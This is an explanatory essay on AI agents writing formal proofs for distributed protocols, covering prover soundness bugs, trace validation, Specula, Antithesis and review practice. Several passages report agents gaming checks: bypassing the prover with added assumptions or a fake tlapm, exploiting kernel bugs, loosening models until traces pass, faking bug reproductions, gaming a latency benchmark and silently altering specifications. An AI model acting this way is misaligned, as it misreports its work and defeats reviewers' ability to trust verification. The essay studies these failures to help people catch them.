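The Lean team's postmortem, quoted at length by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains how both the Lean kernel and an older version of nanoda could accept a proof containing an invalid expression. In Lean, a type can have a parameter that none of its contents mention. In certain nested types, the kernel dropped such parameters without checking them, so a proof could hide an invalid expression there. Nanoda did check these parameters, but the older version had a separate flaw that made it accept the expression. The maintainers had fixed nanoda's flaw a week before they fixed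 the kernel, which they did an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug. Kumar thought the overlap between the two flaws was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda report.

This time, a proof could exploit the bug even through comparator, according to the release notes for the fix (Lean, 2026). The notes advise people who check possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. The notes for version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) list five soundness faults, including the two above, and a possible sixth. Two of them affected comparator users.

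In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that Lean could display a very short proof of the theorem as correct. The cause was a low-level function for cutting up strings, not the kernel. The team found the problem while using GPT-5.6 for code review. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* discusses the Collatz case and notes that soundness bugs have also been found in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

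TLAPS has a shorter list of known faults than Lean, but this is weak evidence that it has fewer faults or is more reliable. Lean has more than one checker, and many people are actively trying to break them, while TLAPS has had less of this attention.

More code has to be correct in TLAPS than in Lean, but an agent has fewer ways to give it unusual input. The Collatz bug was reachable only through metaprogramming, in which a Lean file runs code that constructs declarations and passes them directly to the kernel. A TLA+ proof can't do this because an agent can write only definitions, claims and hints about which facts and provers to use, and TLAPS builds the obligations from them.

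### FuzzTLA and the model checkers

FuzzTLA looks for bugs in the TLA+ model checkers TLC and Apalache by running both on randomly generated specifications and reporting any disagreement. It then alters the most useful specifications and runs both checkers again. It can also build a specification from a random graph, which lets it predict which invariants should fail.

Konnov (2026), in *Who checks the model checkers?*, reports the results of more than 90 testing campaigns with about 20 million specifications:

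| Tool | Findings | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Apalache | 57 | 17 |
| TLC | 26 | 4 |
| Manyan, a new alternative to TLC | 21 | 1 |
| SANY | 4 | 0 |
| Community Modules, a shared library | 2 | 0 |

The other findings include crashes, slow performance and misleading error codes. Some of the incorrect verdicts come from small differences in meaning. For example, whole-number division in TLA+ rounds down, so −7 divided by 2 is −4, but one part of Apalache rounded towards zero, which gives −3.

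Another group of bugs involves sets of functions. The empty function is the only function from the empty set to any set, and there are no functions from a non-empty set to the empty set. Both model checkers got some of these cases wrong. Apalache treated a non-empty set as empty, which removed valid initial states, so it could miss real violations. TLAPS handled this case correctly, which is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the campaigns tested model checkers, not TLAPS.

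These bugs don't make a false theorem pass, so the model checkers aren't part of the trusted base for a proof. *Specification and Verification with the TLA+ Trifecta* (2022) recommends using the model checkers to test a candidate invariant while writing a proof, and agents use them in much the same way. If TLC misses a violation, an agent may spend hours trying to prove a false invariant, but TLAPS should still reject the result. If TLC reports a violation that isn't real, the agent may give up on a good invariant.

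If an agent claims that a theorem is false and submits a run from TLC as a counterexample, the claim depends on TLC having applied the protocol's rules correctly. A person can check one run by hand, even a 58-step run like the one for SlateDB. A "no violation" result is harder to confirm, and TLAPS-Bench relies on such results for its repaired specifications and its translations from Ivy.

### Do agents make checker bugs more dangerous?

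People who write a proof by hand usually have an argument in mind. A checker bug misleads them only if their argument is wrong and the bug happens to hide that particular mistake. An agent may try thousands of variations and keep whatever passes. If the theorem is false, or too hard for the agent, the only attempts that pass may be those that trigger a checker bug.

The chance that a bug lets a bad proof through grows with the number of attempts. Suppose TLAPS accepts one bad proof in 10,000 because of a bug. Someone who submits ten bad proofs has about a 0.1% chance of getting one accepted, while agents that submit 10,000 have about a 63% chance. These numbers are invented, and real attempts aren't independent, since agents tend to repeat similar mistakes. But a large automated search could quickly hit a bug that people never ran into in years of use.

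Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, responded to the Collatz case by saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (Openwall, 2026). He expects such exploits to continue.

No similar evidence exists for TLAPS so far. The three cheating attempts that Cheng and colleagues print all bypassed the prover by adding an assumption, omitting a proof or replacing `tlapm`. Those tricks are easier than finding a logical flaw in TLAPS, but the safeguards now block them, so an agent trained to get proofs accepted would have more reason to look for such a flaw. AI also helps people trying to keep provers sound, as Hulin's discovery and the Trail of Bits review show.

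Checker bugs are a more serious concern than in 2010, but a mistake in the specification is still much more likely. For an important theorem, a full rerun and an Apalache check of the invariant are easy enough to do every time. A proof far shorter than the problem seems to require also deserves suspicion.

One test for a suspicious step is to replace its goal with `FALSE` and run TLAPS again. If the step still passes, either the facts it uses contradict each other or the checker has a bug. Contradictory facts are normal in a proof by contradiction, or when a step rules out an impossible case. Anywhere else, a reviewer should find the source of the contradiction before accepting the proof.

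## Relating the proof to the running system

A TLAPS proof is about a protocol model, but customers run C++ or Go code. The theorem implies nothing about that code until someone shows that it behaves like the model.

People have proved the Raft protocol safe several times, but Lim reports in *finding bugs in raft implementations* that the testing company Antithesis found bugs in every Raft implementation it tested, including HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft. The bugs violated state machine safety, the same property that Claude proved for Schultz's model. In a later post, Antithesis blames implementations that break the assumptions behind Raft's proof, redesign parts of the protocol for speed, or add features the proof never covered.

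*Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) gives an example of a redesign for speed. ZooKeeper's protocol, Zab, contains an action that happens all at once, but the ZooKeeper code carries it out as several concurrent operations. If such an action saves a new epoch and some log entries, and the model does both in one step, the model has no state in which the server saved the epoch but crashed before saving the entries. The real server can reach that state, and the proof doesn't cover it. The paper also found similar gaps to be common in the TLA+ specifications of MongoDB, etcd and three other systems.

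A model that once matched the code can also go out of date. The etcd repository contains a TLA+ model written for comparison with the code, but according to Antithesis it no longer matches the current version.

### Trace validation

The cheaper way to connect the two is a kind of testing called trace validation. Engineers add logging to the code at the points that correspond to the model's actions. They run the system, preferably while injecting faults, and collect the log, or trace. TLC then tries to replay the trace in the model, one event at a time. For one type of event, the replay step looks roughly like this:

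```
ReplayBecomeLeader ==
  /\ Trace[line].event = "BecomeLeader"
  /\ BecomeLeader(Trace[line].server)
  /\ currentTerm'[Trace[line].server] = Trace[line].term
  /\ line' = line + 1
```

`BecomeLeader` is the model's action, with all its conditions. TLC can get past this line of the trace only if the model allows the step and the new term matches the recorded one. The trace can omit some variables, because TLC can search for their values. If TLC reaches the end of the trace, the model allows the run.

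Here is an invented example with five servers. The code counts votes with a counter and adds one whenever a vote message arrives. The model stores the set of servers that voted. During a test, the network delivers b's vote twice:

| Line | Event in the trace | Counter in the code | Voters in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a starts an election and votes for itself | 1 | {a} |
| 2 | b's vote arrives | 2 | {a, b} |
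| 3 | b's vote arrives again | 3 | {a, b} |
| 4 | a becomes leader | 3 | Step not allowed |

TLC gets stuck at line 4, because a and b aren't a majority of five. This is a real bug, since c, d and e could elect another leader in the same term.

On a quiet network, the same code passes the replay even though the bug is still there. Server a gets one vote each from b and c, the counter reaches 3, and the model's set is {a, b, c}. Agreement shows only that the model allows the recorded runs, so the check is about as good as the tests that produced them.

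A trace may also agree with the model because the model is too loose. If someone deleted the majority condition from the model's `BecomeLeader`, the faulty trace would pass too. But the model would then no longer satisfy `LeaderUniqueness`, and TLAPS would reject the proof. Trace validation exposes a model that allows too little, so it complements the proof, which can fail when the model allows too much. Neither check catches behaviour that the model leaves out and no test triggers.

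Setting this up is hard. Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, calls it a gigantic pain and says that almost no existing systems were designed for it, with FoundationDB and TigerBeetle as exceptions. Model-based testing, which instead uses the model to generate test cases for the code, is also hard to set up. When a replay fails, someone still has to work out whether the code, the model or the logging is wrong.

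### Specula

In Specula, agents do most of this work. They derive the model from the code, so they can record which part of the code each action and variable came from. They use that record to decide where to add logging. Then they run the system, replay the traces and repair whatever doesn't match.

Agents tend to cheat at the repairs, often by loosening the model until the trace passes. In the Specula paper, Cheng and colleagues give an example from the Raft code in Kudu, a data store. To make a trace replay, the agent changed the model so that a follower overwrote the rest of its log whenever entries arrived from the leader. The trace passed, but a delayed message could now erase a committed entry in the model. The correct rule is to cut the log only where entries conflict. Specula catches such repairs by running TLC on the repaired model, and in this case TLC found a violation of state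 machine safety.

The agents had to repair the model for all 48 systems. About 60% of the mistakes caught at this stage were in the model, 22% in the logging code and 17% in the invariants.

Many mistakes remained even after trace validation. Once a model agreed with its traces, TLC searched it for violations, and the agents tried to reproduce each one in the real code. They reproduced 47.5% as real bugs, and another 48.8% led to repairs of the model or its invariants. So a model that agrees with its traces, or the invariants stated for it, may still need repair before anyone proves a theorem about it.

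Specula is very good at finding bugs. Of the 249 bugs it found, 207 were new. One was a deadlock that had been in libgomp, the GCC compiler's parallel-programming library, for at least five years. Checking a system cost a median of $57 (range $19 to $168) and took a median of 3.7 hours. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while Claude Code with the same prompts found two without the standard TLA+ tools and three with them.

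The results depend heavily on the language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of Opus 4.8, Specula found only 10 of the 62 bugs. In six cases, Sonnet also faked reproductions of nonexistent bugs by injecting illegal states into the running system.

If Specula finds no violations, however, that doesn't prove its full model is safe. To keep the search small, Specula checks cut-down versions of the model, one per scenario, and some of them leave out crashes. Any violation in a cut-down version is also a violation in the full model, but the full model may have violations that the cut-down versions don't. Cheng and colleagues also write that they can't guarantee the agents model everything correctly, so a mismatch between the model and the code can still hide a bug.

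### Antithesis on etcd and HashiCorp Raft

In November 2026 Antithesis combined trace validation with proof for two Raft libraries in production use, etcd's and HashiCorp's. Claude Fable 5.2 inferred TLA+ models from their code. The team then alternated between model checking, test runs on Antithesis's platform and proof attempts. Each of the three exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. The team patched the bugs and refined the models until it could prove the properties and every test run agreed with the model.

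The models include features that the usual Raft proofs leave out. Both cover snapshots, leadership transfer, and pre-votes, in which a server checks whether it could win an election before starting one. The etcd model also covers changes to the set of servers, which etcd deliberately handles differently from the Raft paper.

The proofs establish election safety, leader completeness and state machine safety. In TLAPS-Bench, no agent proved even election safety for HashiCorp Raft. The models probably explain part of the difference. The HashiCorp model in TLAPS-Bench came from Specula, which builds models for trace validation, while Antithesis designed its own model to make proofs easier. This supports the earlier suggestion that a team should choose its model with the proof in mind. Using a simpler model is legitimate as long as it still has to agree with the traces.

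People reviewed the safety properties by hand, decided which features to include, chose scenarios for model checking and made one refinement to a model.

The result covers only the features in the models, and it applies to the designs after the fixes and workarounds, so an unpatched copy doesn't get the guarantee. The code is still checked against the models only by test runs, although Antithesis's business is producing difficult ones. The three properties are all safety properties, and a cluster can stop making progress without violating them. Specula found that in HashiCorp's library, a leader with a stalled disk keeps sending heartbeats, which stop the other servers from holding an election. The cluster can then neither commit anything nor replace its leader.

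### IronFleet

The link can be proved instead of tested. IronFleet did this in 2015 with three layers: a short specification, a protocol and the code. Hawblitzel and colleagues explain the method with a toy service in which several machines pass around a single lock.

1. The specification's state is a list of machines, in which the nth machine held the lock in epoch n. The only step is to add a machine to the end of the list. Whenever a machine announces that it holds the lock in epoch n, it must be the nth machine in the list.
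2. In the protocol, each machine has an epoch number and a flag for whether it holds the lock. A machine with the lock can give it away in a message that carries the next epoch number. The machine that accepts the message takes over that number and announces that it has the lock.
3. The code does the same with real data structures and network packets.

The proof has to link each layer to the one above. Every protocol step must correspond to zero, one or several steps of the specification. For example, giving the lock away can correspond to adding the next machine to the list, while accepting the lock can correspond to no step. Every step of the code must correspond to protocol steps in the same way. If both proofs succeed, the code does only what the specification allows.

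The first of these proofs is the kind that agents write in TLAPS. The second must cover everything the protocol layer leaves out, such as integer overflow and the conversion of messages into bytes.

Concurrency needs a separate argument. Dafny, the language IronFleet uses, verifies one single-threaded program at a time, and the proofs assume that each machine carries out a whole protocol step at once, but in a real run the steps of different machines overlap. IronFleet shows that the small operations in such a run can be reordered, without changing the outcome, so that the operations of each step are next to each other. Dafny checks the property of the code that makes this reordering possible, but part of the argument exists only on paper.

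The guarantee also assumes that the specification, a short main loop, Dafny, the .NET compiler and runtime, Windows and the hardware are all correct. The method is for new code in a suitable language, so it doesn't help with an existing library.

### Bugs in verified systems

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues tested how well such assumptions hold. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* examined IronFleet, Verdi's implementation of Raft, and a verified key-value store called Chapar. The team found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give clients wrong results.

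None of the bugs was in a verified protocol. Most were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the clients. In Verdi, for example, the code that decoded client requests could fail and crash the server. Other bugs were in the specifications and in the verification tools. One of IronFleet's tools could report success after the prover had crashed, accidentally giving the same false result as the fake `tlapm` script described earlier.

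The study supports verification more than it undermines it, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that verification doesn't work. The proofs seem to have kept bugs out of the part they covered, where a bug takes dozens of steps to appear. The remaining bugs were largely of the kind that ordinary testing finds well, so a verified system still needs tests, particularly where it meets unverified code.

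### Agent-written proofs about code

IronFleet took experts years. In autumn 2026, agents produced proofs about existing code on a much larger scale, but so far they have not produced any about consensus.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest effort, a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude proved properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries that had fuzz tests, which feed random inputs to a library and check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that, for 239 of these tests, no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, given a model of the RISC-V processor and Linux.

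According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

These proofs are about single-threaded programs, not protocols. The property proved, that the program doesn't crash, comes with the test, so nobody has to think it up. A server could satisfy this property and still vote for two candidates in the same term.

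Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal is closer. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about the machine code of libsignal, Signal's own implementation of its protocol. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. This is a property of the whole protocol, and the team writes that nobody had previously connected such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

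A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents wrote the proofs by themselves. The result is about 6.5 million lines of Lean that depend on 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. Lean checks the 6.5 million lines, but people have to trust the specifications and processor rules, and 26,000 lines is a lot to read carefully.

Antithesis points out that both projects model only single-threaded code, while distributed systems are concurrent, and that nobody can yet verify the distributed safety of production systems at this level. IronFleet suggests a way around part of the problem. It also verified one single-threaded program per machine, and it handled the concurrency between machines in a separate argument. This worked because the team wrote the code with that argument in mind. An existing library that runs several threads per machine would be much harder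 to verify this way.

Agents can also write the system from scratch. In *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026), an agent designed a new consensus protocol, implemented it and proved it safe in Lean in about 24 hours, for about $199. In tests with five or nine servers, the protocol's average latency on workloads with many writes was 12% lower than that of the best existing protocol. The safety property is linearizability, which means roughly that clients can't tell the group of servers from a single machine that handles one command at a time.

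The Lean proof, however, covers the design as modelled. The implementation is tested with performance measurements and injected faults, so a gap remains between model and code, even though one agent wrote both. This gap matters because mundane bugs in the code can stop a system from serving clients. In an earlier trial without the specialized harness, a general coding agent wrote a series of implementations, and many of them failed this way because of problems such as faulty connection handling, although a majority of the servers had survived. Burgelin and colleagues also conclude that the process still badly needs a human expert on consensus.

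### Is a proof worth having?

Schultz was impressed by Claude's Raft proof but doubted its practical value. In April 2026, he wrote in *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs* that model checking a large enough finite instance is usually still the better choice, because it is easier to automate and to repeat after a change. He was also sceptical that anyone would ever manage to verify running systems, or even want to. Evidence has since appeared on both sides.

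Cost is now a weaker reason to choose model checking over proof. Helwer says model checking used to offer perhaps 80% of the confidence for 20% of the effort, but a team can now pay for a decent chance of a proof, even if no one can follow it. Prices in TLAPS-Bench support this. GPT-6.1 Sol's proofs cost about $11 each at maximum effort, including failed attempts, which is less than Specula spends on a typical system. Helwer also thinks ease of understanding won't keep finite-state model checkers relevant on its own, and that their other uses are in testing code.

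Proof attempts also reveal mistakes that model checking misses, as they did in the SlateDB and MongoDB models. While formalizing published consensus protocols in Lean, Burgelin and colleagues found four previously unreported safety flaws in the protocols.

Specula found its bugs without proving anything, and most were shallow. Half of the counterexamples from model checking had nine steps or fewer, and 90% had at most 18. These figures make the bugs look a little shallower than they are, because a search can report only what it reaches and would tend to miss runs as long as the 58-step one in SlateDB. Still, a team with an unchecked system and $57 to spend should look for bugs first.

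A proof that takes little effort to produce is useless if it proves the wrong theorem. On detailed protocol models, agents still mostly fail to prove the properties of committed data.

Schultz's point about repeating the check after a change is the strongest part of his argument. TLC can run again overnight, but a proof may need repairs. When the team working on Verdi's Raft swapped two function calls, the repair took about six hours. Agents should reduce the effort needed for such repairs, but a team that changes its protocol every week will care more about how much effort each repair still takes than about the effort of writing the first proof.

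His doubt about running systems has held up less well. IronFleet and Verdi had already shown that new code could be verified, and the Signal proofs show the same for code that people actually use. He is still right for now about production consensus libraries, where the best available result is from Antithesis, a proof about the design with tests to connect it to the code. That approach seems sensible for a protocol that rarely changes and protects data that must not be lost. For most other systems, model checking with trace validation is probably enough.

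## Dividing the work between agents and people

Claude wrote Antithesis's two Raft models, while people chose the features and reviewed the properties. Other projects divide the work differently, even when they describe it similarly. The last row covers the consensus protocol that Burgelin and colleagues' agent designed, because they report people's work in unusual detail.

| Project | Model | Property | Invariant | Proof steps | Who accepted the result |
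|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schultz's Raft proof | Researchers | Researchers | Earlier research | Claude | Schultz, after TLAPS checked it |
| LMGPA (protocol theorems) | Researchers | Researchers | Earlier research | Language model split claims, a program and the provers did the rest | TLAPS |
| IC3Syn | Existing protocols | Existing protocols | Language model proposed clauses, a program chose among them | Mostly agents | TLAPS |
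| TLAPS-Bench | People or Specula, revised by the team | People or Specula, revised by the team | Agent | Agent | TILAPIA |
| TLA-Verus | Public TLA+ code, translated by a program or an agent | As for the model | Agent | Agent | Scripts and a second agent |
| Antithesis | Claude, guided by people | Reviewed by people | The team, using AI | The team, using AI | The team |
| Burgelin and colleagues | Agent | Experts | Agent | Agent | Lean, and experts who compared the model with the code |

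### What "little human intervention" has meant

According to *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs*, Claude worked "with little to no human intervention". This refers to the proof steps, since Claude had the model, the property and the invariant from the start.

LMGPA ran without any help, but its task was smaller because Zhou and Tripakis took the protocol invariants from earlier research. They warn that the language models may have been trained on the published proofs. IC3Syn searched for the invariant without human involvement, but people still stepped in occasionally during the TLAPS proofs.

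In TLAPS-Bench, nobody helps the agent during a run, and each run starts with no memory of the others. Before the runs, Cheng and colleagues tracked down the properties, wrote out the assumptions and repaired the specifications. "End to end" here means from a finished specification to a proof.

TLA-Verus goes furthest. Its agent pipeline has no step at which a person reads a translated specification.

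Burgelin and colleagues rightly put "autonomous" in quotation marks, since people had to correct the agent's work. Their benchmark gave each message a separate random network delay. The agent exploited this by sending each request twice over two connections to the same machine and using whichever copy arrived first. This improved the measured latency but would hardly help on a real network, where two such copies usually arrive together. People found the trick and removed it, along with a flaw that the new protocol had inherited from an older one.

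Even so, the human role has shrunk quickly. When Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that the tool could complete many complex proof steps but needed a human "project manager" to guide it. The agents in TLAPS-Bench work without human guidance.

### What a reviewer should read, and in what order

The property is short, and it determines what matters in everything else. A reviewer should read the formula with all the definitions it uses, then look for bad runs that it permits. For example, `LeaderUniqueness` allows two leaders in different terms, and Raft allows this when an old leader is cut off and the other servers elect a new one. Someone who wanted "never two leaders at once" should find out during this review that the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

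Each assumption is a condition that the real deployment has to meet. The MongoDB theorem, for instance, assumes that transactions respect write conflicts, so it would not apply to a deployment that ignored them.

The model is the longest part to review, so the reviewer can start with the actions that affect the property. For `LeaderUniqueness`, these are the actions that change a server's role, term or votes, including any that determine what a server remembers after a restart. For each action, the reviewer should ask whether the real system can do something that the model rules out.

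An AI-written model needs extra care where the system departs from the textbook. According to SIGOPS, asking a language model for a Raft specification is almost the same as asking it to recall one from training. It makes sense to start with the parts of the code that the engineers know are unusual.

People also need to read any change an agent makes after a failed check. In Computer Things' *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (2025), Claude 3.7 often proposed to fix a race condition by declaring race conditions acceptable, or by adding a constraint that they don't happen. Either change makes the check pass, but a real fix adds a mechanism that prevents the race, such as a lock. Claude 3.7 is old, but the problem persists, as Specula's loosened model of Kudu showed.

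The checker's report comes last because even a perfect report is worthless if it is about the wrong theorem. Scripts can handle the report almost entirely, using the acceptance checks described earlier.

The layout of the files can make review much easier. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) describes a small Rocq project in which an agent wrote nearly all the code and proofs. He found that changed statements are easy to miss among many updated proofs, and he recommends keeping the important statements visibly separate, though he admits he didn't do so himself. The read-only files in TLAPS-Bench provide this separation, so a reviewer mostly doesn't need to read the agent's own file.

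Shared definitions also reduce the amount of review. In Burgelin and colleagues' Lean framework, every protocol uses the same definition of linearizability and the same rules for delivering messages. Once someone has reviewed those, they only need to review the state and rules of each new protocol.

### Why the proof can usually go unread

At maximum effort, GPT-6.1 Sol proved targets from seven TLAPS-Bench specifications. The specifications total 4,327 lines and the proofs total 15,619, about 3.6 lines of proof per line of specification. Schultz's proofs are nearly five times as long as the file he started from, which already included the invariant. The model and proofs for Burgelin and colleagues' protocol total about 98,000 lines of Lean, compared with 8,300 lines of Go for the implementation.

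People can leave the proof unread because TLAPS should reject any wrong step; the proof's length alone would not be a good enough reason. The property still needs a human reader, since TLAPS will accept a proof of the wrong property. The invariant can go unread along with the proof. An agent may propose a strange one, but if it satisfies all three conditions, the property follows.

The proof is still worth looking at when it is suspiciously short, or when a rerun fails or becomes slow and someone has to find the step responsible.

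The invariant is also worth reading before anyone changes the protocol, because it records why the protocol is safe. Astra's invariant for etcd Raft requires every vote a server has sent to have a matching record on disk. If an engineer wants to save time by sending the vote before the disk write finishes, they can see from that clause what would break, and they don't need to read the proof steps.

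### Does it matter if nobody understands the proof?

Helwer thinks an incomprehensible proof is not much of a drawback if you trust the proof system. Some engineers now go further and trust code they haven't read. In *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software*, Brooker (2026) describes a locking library that took about three hours of his time and a day of an AI agent's. He expects it to have the fewest bugs of any code he has written in 30 years, although he hasn't read a line of the implementation. He relies on the interface's design and the tools around the code.

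Spiwack felt the loss more. One proof file for his small SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, grew past 7,000 lines, and he writes that he doesn't know what is going on in it. When a proof took a long time, he couldn't tell whether the agent was lost or the proof was badly organized, so he couldn't help. People who write proofs by hand fix a bad design because they suffer from it. With an agent, Spiwack writes, "the pain is missing", even though the bad design still makes the proof harder.

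These positions are compatible, because Spiwack's trouble was with the engineering and gives no reason to doubt the theorem. Helwer is right about what a proof certifies, but a team that expects to keep a proof for years should want someone to understand at least its outline. An easy way to get an outline is to have the agent write a readable report on each lemma, as Schultz did with Claude.

### Can another agent review the specification?

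Tolmach and Klaus argue that the specification has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easier to produce. Their example is a queue shared between threads. Before proving anything, someone has to decide whether the goal is memory safety, first-in-first-out order or something else, whether memory can run out, and which operations are atomic. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, so they have a financial interest in the conclusion.

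Shan Lu of Microsoft, whose group builds agents that write proofs in Verus, has less obvious reason to play down what agents can do. According to notes on Lu's 2026 talk, *PAgE 2026 Keynote*, the ability agents have demonstrated is writing proofs for fixed specifications that people wrote. The group's larger benchmark has 849 tasks, all from published systems with human-written specifications. This describes what the group tested and doesn't show that agents can't write or review specifications.

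Strelbytska and colleagues have an agent review the agent-written translations in TLA-Verus. Of the 13,608 translations that the pipeline classified as provable, 1,235 were trivial or vacuous, so Verus accepted them with no proof. Some may be faithful translations of trivial properties. Even so, the team needed a simple mechanical test as well as the AI review to find them.

In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent got 89.5% of its Lean statements of graduate-level mathematics to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful. In another they cite, language models wrote Verus specifications that left out assumptions, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. At that rate, a judge would have missed 11 or 12 of the 46 issues in the TLAPS-Bench specifications, though protocol mistakes may be harder or easier to spot.

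Adding more judges would help only if they made different mistakes, and they may not. Cornish and colleagues, also cited by Tolmach and Klaus, gave deliberately false statements to language models trained to translate mathematics into formal language. All the models sometimes silently "corrected" a statement, and those best at translating true statements did it most. If a protocol's design document contained a mistake, the translator might fix it in the same way, and the proof would then cover the corrected protocol rather than the one that was built.

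An AI reviewer is still useful. A person or a model checker can check any fault it reports, so a false alarm does little harm. Its approval is much weaker evidence, so for data that must not be lost, a person should still read the property and the assumptions.

### When the protocol changes

If an engineer changes one of the six actions in Schultz's Raft model and the invariant still works, only the 12 claims about that action, one for each clause of the invariant, need attention. TLAPS should be able to reuse its saved results for most of the other claims.

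The agent has more work to do if the invariant has to change. If it has to strengthen a clause, it must prove the stronger version for all six actions. The other claims remain true because they now have a stronger assumption, but the provers have to run again and may time out. If a clause is false in the new protocol, the agent has to weaken or remove it, and then any claim that relied on it may fail.

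This is the work that Woos and colleagues called their primary challenge in proving Raft by hand. Spiwack found agents good at it. After a small change to the code, the agent fixed the affected proofs, including those in other files. He also points to a verified garbage collector that a colleague moved to a new version of F*, another verification language, with an agent's help. The move still took a lot of work, but considerably less than it would have by hand.

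Nobody seems to have published the cost of repairing an agent-written protocol proof. Spiwack gives no figure for repairs, but he guesses that proofs used about a hundred times as many tokens as the implementation, and he often used up a week's allowance in under two days. The cost of starting again is a rough ceiling on what to spend on a repair. Sol's proofs in TLAPS-Bench cost about $11 each, so a repair that costs much more is probably not worth attempting, although a fresh attempt might fail.

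An agent can also change the theorem during a repair. Spiwack's agent altered his specification, assumed lemmas instead of proving them, and once duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a rewrite was correct. After each repair, the reviewer should check the property, the assumptions and the model, but only needs to read what changed since the last accepted version.

The most dangerous change is one that engineers make to the code without updating the model, because the old proof covers only the model and still passes. Strelbytska and colleagues point out that nothing requires anyone to update the model. A team that relies on a protocol proof should therefore rerun trace validation whenever the relevant code changes, and treat a mismatch as a reason to revisit the proof.

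### What consensus researchers expect

In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin and colleagues answer no to the title's question. They expect agents to change the researcher's job, and they describe work for an expert at every stage.

Before the search, the researchers chose the failure model and the correctness property. They also checked and corrected AI-written notes on 22 papers about existing protocols, which the agent then used as its library. They recommend watching the agent during the search, because a long run in the wrong direction wastes a lot of tokens. Afterwards, they had to find the benchmark trick and check that the Lean model matched the protocol. They also noticed inefficiencies the agent had left, such as batching that makes some writes wait for slower ones.

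The proof was the easiest part for people to hand over to the agent, and it also used the most tokens. Formalization and verification took 710 million of the 778 million, or 91%, even though the agent proved only the final version of the protocol.

Burgelin and colleagues expect researchers to choose the problems, check the results and supply new ideas. They are judging the future of their own profession, mainly from one search, but the benchmark trick and corrected notes they describe support the first two roles well. The case for the third is weaker. They observe that the agent mostly combined known mechanisms, but they had given it a library of known mechanisms and told it to compare and combine them, so the experiment can't show whether an agent could have come up with something new.
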